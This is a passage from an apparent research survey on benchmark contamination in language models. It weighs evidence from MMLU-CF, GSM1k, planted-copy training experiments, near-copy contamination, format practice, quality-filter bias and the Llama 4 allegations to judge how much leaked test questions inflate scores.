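The team used Claude to help check the questions but did not publish a score for it.

These falls are not estimates of inflation, because Zhao and colleagues set out to make a harder test. They had GPT-4o rate questions from 0 to 9 for difficulty. Nearly a third of MMLU's questions rated below 4, while the new selection centred on 6. They then reworded the questions, shuffled the options and, in about half of the questions, replaced one option with "None of the other choices". The paper gives scores after each change, which makes it possible to divide up the fall:

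| | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU | 88.0 | 71.4 | 68.1 |
| New questions, unaltered | 79.8 | 65.3 | 63.8 |
| After rewording | 78.6 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| After shuffling options as well | 77.9 | 62.8 | 61.8 |
| After replacing options as well | 73.4 | 58.2 | 57.1 |

For GPT-4o, replacing answer options accounts for 4.5 of the 14.6 points, and that change makes a question harder even for someone who has never seen it. Rewording and shuffling account for another 1.9 points. The remaining 8.2 points are the gap between MMLU and the unaltered new questions. This gap reflects the greater difficulty of the new questions as well as any inflation of the MMLU score. The paper doesn't separate the two, so difficulty could account for all 8.2 points.

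Errors in the answer key may lower the scores further. In one published example, a question about the advantages of electron beam welding has the options "Absence of porosity", "Welds are clean", "Distortion less" and "All of these", and the key lists "Welds are clean" as the answer.

The new questions may also be contaminated, because they come from public exam sites, as MMLU's did. Models may have trained on the originals, and rewording them does not reliably remove that advantage.

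The paper's appendix has better evidence. When the team applied the same three changes to MMLU itself, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped more than it did on the new questions. Using the same changes on both tests partly removes the problem of difficulty. But adding "None of the other choices" as an option may lower accuracy more on one set of questions than on the other, so the comparison is only suggestive.

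The differences between families are no more informative. Llama 3.3 70B fell by 4.4 points more than Llama 3 70B, almost entirely because its MMLU score was higher. Zhao and colleagues took some MMLU scores from other sources. They note that Llama 3.1 70B's score of 86.0 percent was obtained with step-by-step reasoning, which their own test did not use. If the similar score for Llama 3.3 70B was also obtained that way, much of its extra fall would be due to the difference in prompts.

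MMLU-CF should be more useful for testing later models. Its other 10,000 questions form a public validation set, built in the same way as the private test and matched to it in subject and difficulty. Before publication, nearly every model's scores on the two sets were within about 1 point of each other. If a later model scores several points higher on the public set, it has probably trained on those questions, because differences in difficulty or prompt would not explain the gap.

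### BBH and BoolQ

GSM1k, ConStat, PaCoST and MMLU-CF don't cover BBH or BoolQ, so they cannot show whether the 41-point gap in Meta's analysis of BBH reflects inflated scores. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* replaces BBH's tasks with new ones, but these are harder by design, so a lower score on them is not evidence that a model memorized BBH.

A matched test would be easy to make for much of BBH. A program could generate new word lists to sort, brackets to close and true-or-false expressions to evaluate, with the same lengths and structure as the originals. If Llama 3.1 405B scored about as well on these as on the published questions, memory of particular questions could not explain its high score on those tasks. A matched test for BoolQ would take more work, because it would need recent search queries, passages written after the model's release and the same proportion of "yes" answers.

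### Models that recite more do not fall more

Tests with new questions and recitation tests rank the model families differently, as results for GSM8K show. In the word quiz, Claude 3 Sonnet picked the original wording of GSM8K's test questions far more often than GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B. Yet it scored 1.6 points higher on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the other two models' scores changed by less than 1.5 points. If the quiz measured memory that helps a model answer, Claude's score should have fallen the most.

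On MMLU, GPT-4 correctly filled in far more of the hidden answer options than the open models in the same study. But the score of its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, fell by 16.1 points on MMLU-CF, slightly less than the 16.7-point drop for Llama 2 70B, a much weaker model.

The two rankings could differ even if both kinds of test worked perfectly. A small model may memorise fewer answers than a large one and still gain more points from them. That would fit the results for Llama 3 8B on GSM1k.

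## How much does seeing a test raise the score?

Researchers have to plant test questions in a model's training data to measure how much leaked questions raise its score. Several groups have done this and compared the model with otherwise similar ones, or compared its results on the planted questions with its results on questions they kept out. The gain ranges from nothing to almost all the points on the test. It depends mainly on how often each question appeared in training and how much other text the model was trained on afterwards.

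### How many copies it takes

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. They pooled questions from seven tests, including MMLU, BoolQ and ARC's Easy Set, and inserted some of them 4 to 144 times at random points in the training text. They held back another 10,000. They also removed near-duplicates, so that an inserted question could not reveal the answer to a held-back one.

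Each model below trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that a study of the Chinchilla model recommended for a fixed computing budget. Scores are in percent.

| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

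Four copies of the test raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the largest model's by nearly 16. In pilot runs, a single copy often changed the score by only one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

Models seem to need more copies of a test in their training data to benefit from it when the questions require a written solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen 3, on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Each copy included the 5,000 problems and their worked solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

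All of that gain came from memorization. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, no model solved more than 0.04 percent of them. But models this small can hardly do competition mathematics, so the experiment cannot show how memorization combines with real skill in a model like GPT-4.

The figure of 100 copies does not apply to large models either. The MATH test has about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up 2 percent of its training data. The test would have to appear more than 200,000 times to make up 2 percent of Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens. A much larger model can memorise a test that makes up a far smaller share of its training data, but nobody has measured how small.

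Schaeffer and colleagues also report that one copy of the test is worth more than unlimited computing power. They measured each model's loss on the reference solutions (lower loss means the model finds the text more probable) and fitted the curve

L = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

where C is the computing power used in training and E is the floor that the loss approaches as C grows. For clean data the floor was 3.594, and nearly all the models trained on even one copy got below it. This result concerns the probability of the text, not correct answers, since one copy left the models' scores near zero. It also extrapolates from very small models to infinite computing power.

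### Why short answers are easier to recite

A model that recites a written solution can go wrong at any token. If it has a 99 percent chance of getting each token right, it will recite a 100-token solution without error about 37 percent of the time and a 400-token solution about 2 percent of the time.

The risk of an inflated score depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0, it never does. Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then dropped quickly. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test, but cut those of some heavily contaminated models by a factor of 40. In the largest model, trained on 316 copies, the same change reduced accuracy by about 45 percent on solutions of up to 100 tokens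 and by almost 100 percent on solutions of 400 tokens.

With enough copies, a model can escape this decay. In most of the models, the loss at token t of a solution followed

L(t) ≈ E + A × t^(−α)

which means that the model became surer of the text as it went along. If E is above zero, the chance of reciting the whole solution shrinks exponentially with length. If E is about zero and α is above 1, the total loss stays finite, and the model can recite a solution of any length.

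MMLU, ARC-Challenge and BoolQ lack this protection because each answer is a letter or a single word. That may be why four copies were enough for a clear effect in the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, while ten copies of MATH had almost no effect.

Seeing a short answer in training helps only if the model can connect it with the question in the test's format. *Hubble* inserted some WinoGrande questions into the training data in multiple-choice form, then tested the model on the same questions as fill-in-the-blank sentences. The more copies the model had seen, the less accurate it was on these sentences.

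### What later training erases

The effect of a leaked test can disappear if the model is then trained on enough new text. Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions into one stretch of a small model's training, then continued training it on clean data. After 20 tokens of clean data per parameter, every level of contamination still raised the score. After 100 tokens per parameter, the advantage was gone, even for questions the model had seen 144 times.

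The model fully forgets the test questions only if the text it trains on afterward is new. When it trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the forgetting stopped before it was complete. Questions also had a stronger lasting effect when their copies were spread evenly through training than when they were bunched at the start or the end, and copies from a web crawl are more likely to be spread out.

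A repeat of the experiment used OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and inserted four tests four times each partway through training. Accuracy on the tests rose by 17 points on average. After 13 percent of the remaining training, 87 percent of that gain was gone. A gain of about 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PiQA, with no measurable gain on WinoGrande and ARC's Easy Set.

*Hubble* found the same pattern in models with a billion parameters. By the end of training, the models had no memory of test items inserted only in the first quarter, and they remembered items inserted in the last quarter better than items spread throughout. Magar and Schwartz had found the reverse in BERT, where early contamination helped most. This is partly because BERT's learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, shrank steadily during training, so late examples changed the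 model less. When Magar and Schwartz held the rate constant, late contamination had more effect.

Nobody has run such an experiment on a model the size of Llama 3 405B, but Bordt and colleagues estimate its forgetting from the way developers train. At each step, a common training method shrinks all the parameters slightly (weight decay) before adjusting them. The share of an early adjustment that survives to the end is therefore

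w = product of (1 − learning rate × weight decay) over all later steps

In the small models, forgetting was always faster than the decline in w. For Llama 3 405B, assuming a typical weight decay of 0.1, w falls to about zero only for the first 10 percent of the training data, compared with the first 40 percent for OLMo-7B.

This estimate gives little reason to dismiss contamination in the 405B model. If copies of a question are scattered at random, forgetting the first tenth of the data removes one copy in ten. The model may well have forgotten more than that, but it had less opportunity to forget than the smaller models. Fifteen trillion tokens is about 94 times the Chinchilla amount for the 8B model and 11 times for the 70B model, but less than twice for the 405B model. On these results, contamination from pre-training should have left the strongest trace in the largest Llama. The uncertain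 score drops on GSM1k instead suggested contamination in the 8B models, which made more errors that memorization could correct.

Post-training can also erase memorised answers. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's official training questions. This lowered the test loss for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test and raised it for models that had seen more. Yet most of the models they checked got better at problems with changed numbers. They had learned some mathematics and forgotten some memorised solutions, and in heavily contaminated models the forgetting had the larger effect on the test. A drop in a test score after fine-tuning may therefore mean that the earlier score was inflated.

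### Training on the test near the end

When test questions appear late in training, little training follows to weaken their effect. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of open French and English models, describes a version whose last 100 billion training tokens included test questions from popular benchmarks, drawn from a collection of more than 40. The table compares it with a version trained on similar data, but with only the benchmarks' official training questions included. The "errors removed" columns give the rise in score as a share of the questions the cleaner version got wrong.

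| Test | 8B, without → with test questions | Errors removed | 24B, without → with test questions | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.0 → 64.9 | 27% | 52.2 → 79.8 | 58% |
| ARC-Challenge | 54.9 → 59.2 | 10% | 55.9 → 70.9 | 34% |
| BoolQ | 76.2 → 81.6 | 22% | not given | – |
| HellaSwag | 72.7 → 74.5 | 7% | 75.6 → 88.3 | 52% |

These gains are smaller than one might expect from models trained on the answers. The team had to make benchmark questions 16 percent of the data in the final stage to bring the 8B model's average up to that of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. They suggest that the rest of the data kept the model from memorising everything. When they raised the share above 75 percent, the model memorised the questions, but its scores collapsed if the prompt differed even slightly from the training format.

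The contaminated 8B models also improved on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions that the team had left out of the training data. Their scores rose from 39.4 to as much as 56.3 percent, so some of the improvement did not come from recalling particular answers. Their scores on two other held-out tests barely moved. Part of the MMLU gain may likewise reflect practice with exam questions in general.

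Google showed that such practice can quickly raise a much larger model's score. It trained Gemini Pro and Gemini Ultra for 100 extra steps on web text that corresponded to HellaSwag's training questions and that it had kept out of pre-training. With one worked example in the prompt, Pro then scored 89.6 percent on the validation questions and Ultra scored 96.0. The scores Google published as decontaminated were 84.7 and 87.8 percent, with ten examples in the prompt. The apparent rises of 4.9 and 8.2 points are only a rough guide, because Google did not report one-example scores from before the extra training.

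In the published ten-example results, Ultra trailed GPT-4 by 7.5 points, but after the extra training steps it led by 3.7 points with one example. Google had not trained it on the validation questions themselves, so this was not contamination in the strict sense. A developer whose web crawl included more of those pages would get some of the same benefit without knowing it.

Smaller fine-tuning experiments confirm that the size of the effect depends on how the model is trained on the test questions. Dekoninck and colleagues trained models on questions from ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU, with methods ranging from many passes over exact copies to a single pass over reworded ones mixed with unrelated instructions. The models' contamination, as measured by ConStat, ranged from 0 to 80 percent. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) also reports large gains that vary widely.

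### Near copies with the same meaning

The experiments so far mostly used exact copies, which developers can filter out. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* looked for training examples that are worded differently from a test item but would teach a model to solve it. The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1 percent of its pre-training data. They picked the texts closest in meaning to each item, then had a Gemini model judge whether each one was a near copy.

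A search for near copies found at least one for 76 percent of the problems in a Codeforces test set and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Common filters would have missed nearly all of these copies. OpenAI's 50-character search, for example, removed 6.5 percent of the matching pairs for Codeforces and 0.3 percent for MBPP. A high count does not mean that anyone leaked the test. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written without knowing about MBPP. The search for near copies did not cover MMLU, BBH, ARC-Challenge or BoolQ.

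The researchers measured the effect by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on one half of a test and scoring it on both halves. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles. The near-copy column shows the best result among the versions they tried.

| Test | Before | Exact copies, seen / unseen half | Near copies, seen / unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 87.5% / 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% |
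| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on questions it had not trained on. It had learned how to answer that kind of question, helped by worked solutions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the training examples. The paper calls this shallow generalization because accuracy on a related test of detective stories did not improve. That comparison is weak evidence, since Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on the related test, close to the 24 percent expected from guessing. Training on near copies of MBPP questions also raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55 to 67 percent, which looks more like a real improvement in programming.

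Near copies had little effect on ZebraLogic scores, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Olmo 3 was also poorly suited to that test, because its post-training data already contained exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the puzzles. Olmo 3's developers had reported ZebraLogic scores and have since fixed the error.

A further experiment used a more realistic level of contamination, with four near copies of each of 125 MuSR questions in a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through this set, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of the questions than models trained on clean data. The Qwen results are better evidence, because part of Olmo 3's gap came from the clean model getting worse during training. The level of contamination was still partly artificial. Olmo 3's data had no near copies of MuSR, so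 the researchers took the rate from MBPP and applied it to all 125 questions at once, which made 5 percent of the fine-tuning data practice for a single test.

*Hubble* found almost no carry-over to unseen questions, and training on its paraphrases of MMLU questions did not improve results even on the originals. Two differences from the soft contamination study could explain this. *Hubble* added bare questions and answers to the pre-training data of fairly weak models, while the soft contamination study used worked reasoning to train models that could already solve many of the problems. MuSR questions also require the same few kinds of reasoning, whereas seeing an MMLU question on accounting does little to help a model answer one on virology. Of the four main tests, BBH is the most likely to be affected by near copies, because each of its tasks repeats one type of problem.

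### What exposure could add to the four tests

The earlier formula for inflation, m × (1 − a), used the share m of answers that a model had memorised. For exact copies, these experiments split m into two factors:

inflation ≈ f × r × (1 − a)

f is the share of the test that was in the training data with its answers, and r is the share of the model's errors on those questions that exposure corrects. As before, a is the model's accuracy on unseen questions. The table sets r to 1, which assumes that exposure corrects every error on the leaked questions. The values of f for MMLU and ARC-Challenge are the shares that Xu and colleagues found in DCLM-baseline, and the value for BBH is the highest in the Common Crawl releases of 2025. Nobody has published a count of leaked BoolQ labels, so the 10 percent for BoolQ is only an illustration.

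| Test | Share leaked (f) | Most it could add if a = 70% | Most it could add if a = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28.4% | 8.5 points | 2.8 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 34.1% | 10.2 points | 3.4 points |
| BBH | 3.2% | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |
| BoolQ | 10% (assumed) | 3.0 points | 1.0 points |

A realistic r would lower these figures considerably. The 24B *Gaperon* model's rates were 58 percent for MMLU and 34 percent for ARC-Challenge. At those rates, a model scoring 90 percent would gain about 1.6 points on MMLU and 1.2 on ARC-Challenge. Gaperon's developers deliberately trained it on the questions late in training, so scattered web copies would probably add less. Such gains are still enough to reverse the 0.4-point lead of Claude 3 Opus over GPT-4 on MMLU, but they are far smaller than the 41-point gap in Meta's BBH analysis. Exact copies could explain that whole gap only if Llama 3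 405B had memorised the answers to about three quarters of BBH.

Exposure can also differ greatly from test to test within one model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports the share of test items that leaked into four recent base models. For ERNIE-5.5-Flash, the share was 6.9 percent for MMLU, 2.7 percent for ARC-Challenge and 2.0 percent for BBH, but 80.1 percent for GSM8K. For the other three models, it was 0.5 percent or less for MMLU and zero for ARC-Challenge. If a model is 90 percent accurate without exposure, leaking 6.9 percent of a test's items could raise its score by at most 0.7 points, and leaking 80.1 percent could raise it by at most 8.

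A flagged percentage gives only a rough value for f, and the same value can accompany very different effects. In *Llama 2* (2023), for example, Meta found that 8.4 percent of HellaSwag's questions heavily matched the training data. Li and colleagues cite a 7.4-point gap between the 70B model's scores on those questions and on the rest. Even if memory caused the whole gap, it added only about 0.6 points to the overall score. On MMLU, where the share of matching questions was slightly higher, Meta saw signs of a benefit only in the humanities subjects.

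The percentage of a test flagged as contaminated does not set an upper limit on how much contamination raises the score, because training on some questions can improve answers to others. In the MuSR experiment with exact copies, an overlap search would have flagged half the test. Olmo 3's score on the whole test rose by nearly 22 points, but the estimated performance gain, which compares the whole test with its clean subset, would have been 0.3 points.

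## Can differences between families be traced to training data choices?

If one model recites more of a test than another, the obvious explanation is that its developer let more of the test into the training data. But recall also depends on how late in training the copies came, how large the model is, what post-training changed and how the investigator asks. A simplified formula shows how these factors combine:

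recall = q × [1 − (1 − c)^(s × k)]

Let k be the number of copies of each question in the training data, and s the share of those copies that came late enough that later training did not erase their effect. Let c be the chance that one such copy leaves the model able to recite the question, and q the share of requests in which the model tries to recite it. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Copies (k) | Surviving share (s) | Chance per copy (c) | Attempts (q) | Recall |
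|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 33 | all | 2% | 100% | 49% |
| Large | 3 | all | 20% | 100% | 49% |
| Small, with most copies early in training | 33 | one third | 2% | 100% | 20% |
| Large, after post-training against reciting | 3 | all | 20% | 50% | 24% |

The first two models have the same recall, although the small one trained on 11 times as many copies. The last two rows differ in recall from the first two, with no change in the number of copies. An outsider testing a closed model sees only the final column.

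A larger model can reach similar ability with less exposure to benchmark questions. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers reset the last layer of two Qwen2.5 models and retrained them on news text mixed with MMLU questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model regained similar ability from a much smaller share of MMLU than the 0.5-billion-parameter model. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the mix, 80 runs of the smaller model that differed only in their random starting values split into a group that learned the task and a group that did not. The experiment measured how well models relearned a task, not whether they could recite the questions, but it shows that identical data can produce very different models.

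Results also depend on the format of the question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became able to retrieve facts in different formats during training. The model could complete sentences after 70,000 training steps and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but a negated form of multiple choice took 868,000. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one used completion and the other used multiple choice.

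### Two corpora that researchers could search

Singh and colleagues provide the best comparison of families with known training data. They searched both the Llama 1 corpus and The Pile, applying the same overlap rules to four Llama 1 models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three Pythia models, from 1.4 to 12 billion. In the Llama 1 corpus, their best rule for each test flagged more than half the items on 8 of 13 tests. In The Pile, it flagged about half or more on only four of the 13.

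The estimated gains differed too. MBPP is the set of basic Python exercises, and TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions.

| Test | Gain, Llama 1 65B | Gain, Pythia models | Llama 1 models that gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 25 points | about 2 to 8 points | larger, slightly |
| HumanEval | 18 points | about 2 to 8 points | larger |
| MMLU | 10 points or more | about 2 to 8 points | larger |
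| HellaSwag, PiQA | 10 points or more | about 2 to 8 points | smaller |
| GSM8K, MATH | significant | none found | larger |
| MBPP | significant | none found | not stated |
| TriviaQA | significant | significant | smaller |

The method treats matches that did not help a model as false alarms, so the two apparent findings, that Meta's corpus contained more test material and that its models benefited more from it, are not independent. For GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, a lenient threshold could flag up to about 90 percent of the items as matching The Pile, but the method counts The Pile as uncontaminated because the Pythia models did no better on the flagged items.

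The Llama models also gained more for each percentage point of the test flagged as contaminated. Singh and colleagues infer that larger or better models make more use of the test material they saw in training, but one of their examples shows how hard this is to establish. A GSM8K problem asks how many wheels remain after someone assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The longest matching text in the Llama 1 corpus was "cars and 73 motorcycles". The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones did not, and Singh and colleagues think the match probably helped. But the phrase contains neither the question nor the answer, and larger models solve more arithmetic problems anyway.

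On HellaSwag, smaller Llama models gained more than larger ones, but the reverse was true for Pythia. The Pythia models were probably weak enough that extra capacity helped, while the largest Llama models already answered most questions correctly.

Researchers could search both corpora in this case, but the difference between the families still combines the effects of data, size and general ability. Singh and colleagues call their analysis correlational and note that only retraining a model without the flagged items would establish the cause. Differences in item difficulty might also explain their 25-point gain on BBH, as they might Meta's 41-point gain for Llama 3.

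### Practice with the format of a test

Training data can give a model an advantage on a benchmark even if it includes none of the test questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding question-and-answer data to pre-training or choosing a data mix by how well trial models score on benchmarks. The paper cites Llama 3 as an example of the second practice. OpenAI's use of GSM8K and MATH training questions for GPT-4 would also count as training on the test task.

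They compared 56 base models, all with a known number of training tokens, and fitted

score = α × max(0, log C − c₀) + θ × N + r

where C is the computing power used in pre-training, c₀ is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computing power. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and fitted the equation again. For multiple choice, this was about 100,000 training questions from other tests. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 maths examples.

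| Test and format | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Challenge, multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, scored by the probability of each answer's text | not significant | – |

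For the last row, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored models by which answer text they gave the highest probability, instead of asking for a letter. Newer models then had no clear advantage on any of the three tests. The researchers conclude that newer models are better at multiple choice, not that they memorised more MMLU questions.

Practice probably explains most of the gap between newer and older models, but contamination could produce some of the same pattern. A model that had memorised "the answer is C" would do better only when asked for a letter. Tuning all the models equally might also erase memorised answers, as fine-tuning did in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments with MATH. The best evidence for the practice explanation comes from a separate experiment, in which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the practice material only to older models. This created gaps of 8.6 points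 on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger than the real ones, so practice alone is enough to explain the newer models' lead.

It can also change how families rank. Before tuning, Qwen 1.5 was ahead of Llama 2 at equal computing power, and no Pythia model did better than guessing on MMLU. After tuning, all three families followed nearly the same trend. The main study did not include GPT-4, Claude or Gemini, whose weights are not public. If their developers gave them different amounts of practice, a lead of a few points on MMLU could reflect that choice about training data rather than leaked questions.

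### Filters that favour exam questions

Developers usually keep only a small part of the web pages they collect. Many choose pages with a classifier, a small program that rates each page for quality. This filtering can unintentionally raise the share of test questions in the training data.

The team behind *Gaperon* tested four such classifiers. They hid 35 test items from MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, among 99,965 ordinary web documents and had each classifier rank all 100,000. The classifier used for the DCLM dataset put every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5 percent. If a developer keeps only that top 5 percent, the share of test items rises by a factor of

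1 ÷ 0.05 = 20

The DCLM classifier's examples of good text were synthetic instructions and popular posts from a forum where people explain things simply. A test item with a short question, a direct answer and some reasoning resembles both. Another classifier, trained to find educational pages, also ranked test items high. *Gaperon*'s own classifier, trained on broader judgements of accuracy, clarity and usefulness, did not noticeably favour them.

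The experiment used only 35 items, each as a separate document with its options and solution. On the web, a question may share a page with advertisements or forum chatter, which could lower its rank. Still, the result is consistent with what happened to Olmo. *Gaperon* reports exact copies of about 1 percent of MMLU's questions in the training data for Olmo 1, and 24 percent in that for Olmo 2, whose developers had switched to the DCLM classifier. They had also changed other parts of the data, so the classifier may not explain the whole rise. Some matches were harmless, such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

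One source of matches was an educational site that had a large part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations. *Gaperon* calls this a leak, but the questions may well have been on the site before they were in MMLU. Either way, a developer who selected such pages for their quality would have trained on test questions and their answers.

### Questions that users send, and text from other models

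Closed models may also pick up test questions from the researchers who evaluate them. Balloccu et al. (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, examined 255 papers and OpenAI's data policy. They report that researchers exposed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks in the first year after release.

Exposure here means that OpenAI received the items, whether or not it trained on them. The first version of GPT-4 could not have learned from questions that people sent after its release, so this kind of exposure matters mainly for later versions. Most test prompts also leave out the correct answer, although worked examples in a prompt include their answers, and researchers who ask a model to grade answers may give it the answer key.

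Benchmark questions that users typed into chatbots may have affected the families differently. Anthropic says it trained no Claude 3 model on users' prompts. A researcher who runs Llama on a private computer sends nothing to Meta, but Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* records that Llama 4's pre-training data included people's interactions with Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Any MMLU questions pasted into that chatbot could have entered the data.

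Training cutoff dates also create differences between families, because copies of a test accumulate online. Claude 3's training data ran to August 2023 and Llama 3's to the end of that year, both after GPT-4's release in March 2023.

Synthetic data can carry a memorised test question from one family into another. For fine-tuning, the *Gaperon* team used Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions that includes text from other language models, and had Llama 3.1 70B translate it into French. There is no evidence that a test question came in that way, but if one had, an investigator might have blamed the team's web crawl.

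### Accident, carelessness and intent

A match between a test and a training corpus shows that the corpus contained the matching text, but not why. Judging a developer's conduct would require records of what people knew and did.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The developer tried to remove the test, but some copies got through | A filter from before training with the test on its list, and copies in a form that the filter could miss |
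| Carelessness | The developer planned to report a score on the test but took no reasonable steps to remove it | Plans for the evaluation, a filter list without the test, or warnings that nobody followed up |
| Intent to inflate | Someone added test items, or kept them, in order to raise the score | Messages or data recipes that name the test files, and a published score with no mention of them |

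The bug that left test items in GPT-3's data was an accident, because OpenAI had built a filter to remove them and described how it failed. The *Gaperon* models are harder to classify. The team considered removing test questions from the main training data but decided against it, partly because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not removed them thoroughly. They later chose to train one version on test questions. The team disclosed both choices, so they were not deceptive even though they were deliberate.

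They also used game theory to explain why other developers might make the same choice. In the game, each developer picks a level of contamination, which improves test scores but worsens the model's writing and carries some risk of detection. If customers and investors care more about scores than about writing, and mild contamination is hard to detect, the most profitable level is above zero. This account of the incentives is plausible, but it is not evidence about any company's behaviour.

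Developers can document the care they took to keep test items out of training data more easily than outsiders can prove they took none. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes how its developers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH-500. They looked for exact matches, near copies and tasks with the same meaning, used the full text of each item, and listed their sources. A computer can handle the roughly 5 million pairs this involves. A pre-training corpus of trillions of tokens would need a first search that takes less computation, but most post-training sets are small enough for similar checks.

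### The dispute over Llama 4

In April 2025, just after Meta released Llama 4, an anonymous post appeared on a Chinese-language forum, supposedly by a researcher in Meta's generative AI group. According to a translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the post alleged that leadership had suggested mixing test sets into the post-training data to make the results look acceptable. The writer claimed to have resigned over this.

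The post was unverified when VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* covered it, and many readers doubted that it was authentic. The post also repeated a rumour that a Meta vice-president of AI had resigned for the same reason. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of research, had announced her departure the week before, but she worked in a separate research group, spoke warmly of the company and promoted the Llama 4 release.

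Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained on test sets: "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to services that had not yet set the model up properly. Users pointed to poor results on independent tests, such as 16 percent on a set of 225 coding tasks. This low score is compatible with training on other tests, but also with a faulty set-up or a weak model.

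A separate complaint was well founded. On LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules allowed customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "experimental". But Meta did not say that the result was for a different version from the one people could download.

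Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". In the same interview, quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

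These statements confirm that Meta presented its results misleadingly, but not that it trained on test sets. A company can selectively report the best version's score on each benchmark without having any test questions in its training data. LeCun was a senior insider but, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, had almost no part in Meta's language models after the first Llama. The allegation of training on test sets therefore still rests on an anonymous, unverified post that Meta denies.

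Outsiders could still test Llama 4 on matched new questions, as the GSM1k team did with earlier models. But only the post-training data and Meta's internal messages could show whether anyone added test questions on purpose.

### What open training data makes possible

With Olmo, an investigator can count copies of a question, read the pages they came from and compare the model's scores on questions with and without copies. *Gaperon* did this for HellaSwag, separating its WikiHow scenes from those based on video captions. It searched Olmo 2's training data for the last sentence of each WikiHow scene followed by its correct ending, and found matches for 19 percent of them, typically with 12 copies each.

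| Model | Video captions | All WikiHow items | WikiHow items found in Olmo 2's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B | 59.7% | 72.4% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.3% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.2% | 77.7% | 79.6% |
| *Gaperon* 1.5B (before training on test questions) | 48.8% | 53.8% | 55.9% |

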